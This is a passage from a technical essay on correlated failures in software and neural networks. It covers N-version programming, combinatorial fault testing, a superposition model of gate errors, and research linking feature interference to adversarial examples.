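We can calculate from the published counts how much voting would have helped. An average program failed on about 700 cases in a million. In an average group of three, at least two programs failed on about 37 cases in a million, so voting would have cut failures by a factor of 19. If the programs had failed independently, at least two would have failed on only about one case in a million, and voting would have cut failures by a factor of more than 600. When one program failed, a second program picked at random also failed about 1.8 percent of the time, which happens to be close to β for the pumps.

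The programmers tended to make the same mistakes. About half of the 45 faults involved two or more programs. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, which is false on a computer with limited precision. More than one forgot that three points on a straight line can form an angle of either 0 or 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder than others for everyone.

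A short formula shows why this matters. Let θ be the share of programmers whose program would fail on a given input. For two programs written separately,

$$P(\text{both fail}) = \mathbb{E}[\theta^2] = \big(\mathbb{E}[\theta]\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta)$$

The first term is the value we would expect if failures were independent. The second is above zero whenever some inputs are harder than others, even if the programmers never influence each other.

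The experiment covered one small problem, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. The 19-fold improvement from voting is substantial, and Knight and Leveson didn't conclude that voting is useless. They objected to calculating a system's reliability by multiplying its versions' failure probabilities, which assumes that the versions fail independently. Butler and Finelli point out in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify this assumption at the highest reliability levels, because the failures testers would need to observe are too rare.

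Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people are again experimenting with writing many versions of a program, because language models have made programs easy to write. If one model writes all the versions, they may share its misunderstandings, just as the students' programs shared misunderstandings. Developers should therefore measure how often the versions fail together before relying on a vote among them.

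### Faults that need several conditions at once

Some faults appear only when two or more conditions hold at once. A microwave might fail only on high power with the timer set to 20 minutes. Testing each setting separately could miss this fault, but testing every combination is usually impossible, since a device with 20 settings, each with ten possible values, has 10²⁰ combinations.

In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (2004), Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo studied how many conditions must occur together to trigger a software failure. They examined 329 error reports from a large NASA data system and compared them with earlier studies. Of 109 medical device recalls with enough detail to judge, 97 percent involved faults that testing every pair of settings could have found, and the most complicated fault needed four conditions. In a web browser and a web server,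 one or two conditions triggered more than 70 percent of failures. No failure in any of the systems needed more than six conditions.

Combination testing is practical because a single test covers many combinations at once. With 20 settings that each have ten possible values, there are 4,845 ways to choose four settings and 10,000 ways to set each choice, giving 48,450,000 combinations. Each test covers 4,845 of them, so covering them all takes at least 10,000 tests. A real test set might need 20,000, because some overlap between tests is unavoidable. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* recommends testing all combinations of four to six settings for strong assurance, but says this doesn't guarantee finding every fault.

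The limit of six conditions comes from failures that somebody noticed and reported. A fault that needs nine conditions would rarely occur, so it would rarely reach a bug database. The Pentium bug was a fault of this kind that did get reported. If each bit of the divisor counts as a separate setting, the bug occurs only when ten bits have particular values and the numerator is also suitable. Tests that covered every combination of six bits could still have missed it.

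Neural networks have far more parts to combine. A network with 10,000 components has about 50 million pairs and 167 billion sets of three. A text that used 200 components at once would cover 19,900 pairs, so in theory about 2,500 texts could cover every pair. But a tester can't directly choose which components a text uses. Many pairs may never occur in any sensible text, and the tester would have to find or write texts for the rest.

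### Many gates reading one vector

In a network with superposition, the components also share storage. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Two Geometries of Computation in Superposition*, worked out what this does to their failures in a mathematical model of one layer:

1. There are *m* possible features. Each has a random direction in a space of *d* dimensions, with a length of about 1.
2. On each input, *k* randomly chosen features are active. The layer adds their directions to make one stored vector. The number *d* is the layer's width.
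3. To read a feature, the layer multiplies the stored vector by that feature's direction, number by number, and adds up the results. The reading is about 1 if the feature is active and about 0 if it isn't, plus interference with a typical size of σ = √(*k*/*d*).
4. A gate answers a yes-or-no question about a few features. To decide whether two features are both active, it adds their readings and answers yes if the total is above a threshold. Without interference the total would be 0, 1 or 2, so the threshold lies between 1 and 2.

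The layer has such a gate for every pair of features. How wide must it be to work? The answer depends on which of four standards it has to meet:

| Standard | What it protects | Width with the threshold at 1.5 | Width with the best threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| The expected share of wrong outputs approaches 0 | A typical gate | *d*/*k* grows without limit | The same |
| The chance of any wrong output approaches 0 | A typical input | 8*k* log *m* | 2*k* log *m* |
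| The expected number of wrong outputs approaches 0 | The total number of errors | 16*k* log *m* | 4*k* log *m* |
| Every output is right for every choice of active features | Every input | Order *k*² log *m* | – |

The logarithms are natural, and the formulas describe very large layers in which log *m* is much greater than log *k*. The first standard doesn't depend on the number of features. The last standard covers an opponent who knows the directions and chooses the active features to cause an error.

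Li and colleagues argue that the right standard depends on how people use the outputs. If a single error spoils the whole batch, the outputs for a typical input must all be right. If each error does separate harm, the expected number of errors matters. The average score is enough for someone who uses only one randomly chosen gate.

### A tiny average error and a layer that is usually wrong

Take *k* = 1,024 active features out of *m* = 1,024⁴, or about 1.1 trillion. There are then about 6 × 10²³ gates. Li and colleagues simulated 4,096 random draws of the directions and active features at each of several widths, and calculated the expected number of errors exactly:

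| Width | Draws with every output right (%) | Expected number of wrong outputs | Expected share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 164,032 | 0 | 2.5 million | 4.1 × 10⁻¹⁸ |
| 273,387 | 15.5 | 427 | 7.1 × 10⁻²² |
| 328,064 | 82.5 | 6.7 | 1.1 × 10⁻²³ |
| 369,072 | 97.3 | 0.33 | 5.4 × 10⁻²⁵ |

At a width of 273,387, at least one output is wrong on 85 percent of draws, although the expected share of wrong outputs is 7.1 × 10⁻²². The average is so low because nearly all the gates have two inactive features as inputs. Their totals are close to 0, far below the threshold, and together they contribute only about 10⁻⁵⁴ expected errors. Gates with one or two active features are more likely to fail, but they are a tiny fraction of the total.

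The table also tests the two rules for combining probabilities. At a width of 328,064, the expected number of errors is 6.7. If the gates failed independently, only about 0.1 percent of draws would be free of errors, but 82.5 percent were. At 369,072, the union bound correctly limits the chance of any error to 33 percent, but this is about 12 times the observed rate of 2.7 percent.

### Why the errors come in bursts

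The gates fail together because they share readings. Each active feature takes part in more than a trillion gates. If interference makes its reading unusually high, all those gates move closer to a wrong answer at once.

At a width of 273,387, interference has a typical size of about 0.061, and the threshold Li and colleagues use is about 1.62. In roughly one draw in 2,000, some active feature gives a reading of 1.30 or more. An inactive feature then needs a reading of only 0.32 to push the total over the threshold. That is more than five times the typical interference, but more than 80,000 of the trillion inactive features will reach it, and all of them will give wrong answers because of the same high reading.

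Such bursts raise the expected number of errors without making errors much more common. They also make it hard to estimate that number by testing. At a width of 369,072, the average from 4,096 draws was 0.063 errors with a standard error of 0.011, while the true value was 0.33. The draws missed the rare bursts that account for most of the total, so the standard error was misleadingly small.

The required width follows from the extreme readings. Let λ₁ be the number of standard deviations that the largest of *k* random readings typically reaches, and λ₀ the same for the *m* − *k* inactive features. The threshold has to be above the highest total with one active feature and below the lowest total with two:

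$$1 + \sigma(\lambda_1 + \lambda_0) \;<\; \text{threshold} \;<\; 2 - 2\sigma\lambda_1$$

There is room for a threshold only if σ(3λ₁ + λ₀) is less than 1. Since σ² is *k*/*d*, this means

$$d > k\,(3\lambda_1 + \lambda_0)^2$$

In the example, λ₁ is about 3.1 and λ₀ is about 7.05, which gives the width of roughly 273,000. The change from failure to success begins at this width, so the layer needs to be wider to work dependably.

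The paper's two geometries illustrate the dependence. Each gate with one active feature is a point on a plot of the interference in the active reading against the interference in the inactive one. If every gate had its own independent readings, the points would fill a disc. Because the gates share readings, the points form a grid inside a rectangle, or a box when gates have more inputs. The rectangle fits inside the disc, so its most extreme total is smaller, and a narrower layer can keep a typical input free of errors. Counting expected errors ignores the sharing, so it uses the disc. The advantage disappears if no two gates share a feature.

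For a very large number of features, the disc requires twice the width of the rectangle. The gap is smaller in less extreme cases. With *m* = *k*⁴ and the threshold at 1.5, the formulas give 80*k* log *k* for the disc and 72*k* log *k* for the rectangle, a difference of 11 percent.

The threshold is a shared component. At a width of 369,072, Li and colleagues' threshold is about 1.60, and it gave perfect outputs on 3,984 of 4,096 draws. A threshold of 1.5 gave perfect outputs on only two. Someone testing random gates one at a time would almost certainly find no error with either threshold.

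### Checking the extremes

Because all the gates use the same readings, a tester can check every gate on a given input without running them all. Five readings are enough:

- If the largest active reading plus the largest inactive reading is below the threshold, every gate with one active feature is right.
- If the two largest inactive readings add up to less than the threshold, every gate with no active feature is right.
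- If the two smallest active readings add up to more than the threshold, every gate with two active features is right.

To find those extremes, the tester still has to calculate all *m* readings, which is far less work than checking about *m*²/2 gates. In the example, the tester calculates a trillion readings instead of checking 6 × 10²³ gates. The check doesn't need random directions, and it is exact for the input being tested. But the tester needs a list of the features and has to know which ones are really active, and the gates must all combine their readings in the same way with the same threshold.

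It also gives a margin, the amount by which the gate closest to failing avoids an error. A tester can record the margin on every input, even when nothing fails, and extend the trend to estimate the chance of a failure, much as Jones and colleagues do with their riskiest queries. Li and colleagues propose trying the check on small trained networks to see whether shared extreme readings predict the networks' failures.

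### How far real networks differ from the model

The model has a single layer and assumes that features are either on or off, that the active ones are chosen at random, and that their directions are random and independent. A second layer would have to store the results of the first, and 1,024 active features make 523,776 active pairs. For several layers, Li and colleagues have only a union bound, which ignores how errors in one layer cause related errors in the next.

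Real layers also carry information that a set of gates doesn't use. If the gates read only a quarter of the active directions, the required widths are four times as large. But these widths apply only to gates that compare sums of readings with a threshold. Li and colleagues show that if the features could be stored in any way, about 2*k* numbers would be enough for all pairs, though the gates would then have very small margins.

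In *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) compared 40 published sets of learned directions, 24 from sparse autoencoders and 16 from the weights of one model, with random directions of the same number and width. With the best possible linear reading, all 40 had more interference than the random directions. Their average squared interference was 0.6 to 20 percent above the theoretical minimum, compared with at most 0.05 percent for the random directions. When enough features are active at once, there is at least one feature that no weighted sum with a threshold can reliably recover. The learned sets reached this point with 4 to 40 fewer active features than the random ones.

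Autoencoders trained on a model with random weights showed close to the minimum interference, so the extra interference reflects what the real models had learned. The widths in Li and colleagues' table are therefore probably too optimistic for the worst-placed features. Typical use may be less affected. Borobia and colleagues stress that their failure point is a worst case. A trained network can also give overlapping directions to features that rarely occur together, which the random model doesn't allow for.

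### Interference and adversarial examples

The fourth standard in Li and colleagues' table needs much more width because an adversary can make tiny effects add up instead of cancelling. The adversary in the earlier example did this by switching off only the pieces that raised a word's score.

This may help explain adversarial examples, which are inputs with changes too small for a person to notice that still fool a network. Elhage and colleagues suggested the connection in 2022. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested it on 30 small networks that compress 100 features into 20 numbers. They trained the networks on inputs with different levels of sparsity to vary the amount of superposition. Networks with more superposition were generally easier to fool, apart from a dip where the networks stored features in pairs pointing in opposite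 directions. Training against attacks reduced superposition, as Elimadi later found too. In the networks Gorton and Lewis compared in detail, average interference was about twice as high after ordinary training as after training against attacks.

Gorton and Lewis also studied ResNet18, a real image classifier, in versions that other researchers had trained against attacks of different strengths. Sparse autoencoders rebuilt the activations of the more robust versions more accurately, which Gorton and Lewis take as a sign of less superposition. But nobody can measure superposition in a real network directly, and training against attacks might make activations easier to rebuild for some other reason. They also couldn't change the amount of superposition in a real network to test whether the network became easier to fool. Even in the small networks, superposition explained only part of the robustness,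 because robust networks were often more robust than their level of superposition would predict.

*Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) reports that the arrangement of overlapping features can predict which classes are easiest to attack and whether an attack on one network also works on another. It covers small networks and vision transformers, and concludes that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable but may not be necessary. A linear classifier with one output, for instance, has no features in superposition, but many tiny changes to its inputs can still add up to a wrong answer.

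Interference between features in superposition can cause adversarial examples, which matters for testing components even if superposition doesn't explain most of these examples. Someone who tests one feature at a time would measure only harmless effects, and could pass every component in a network that fails when many of them act together.
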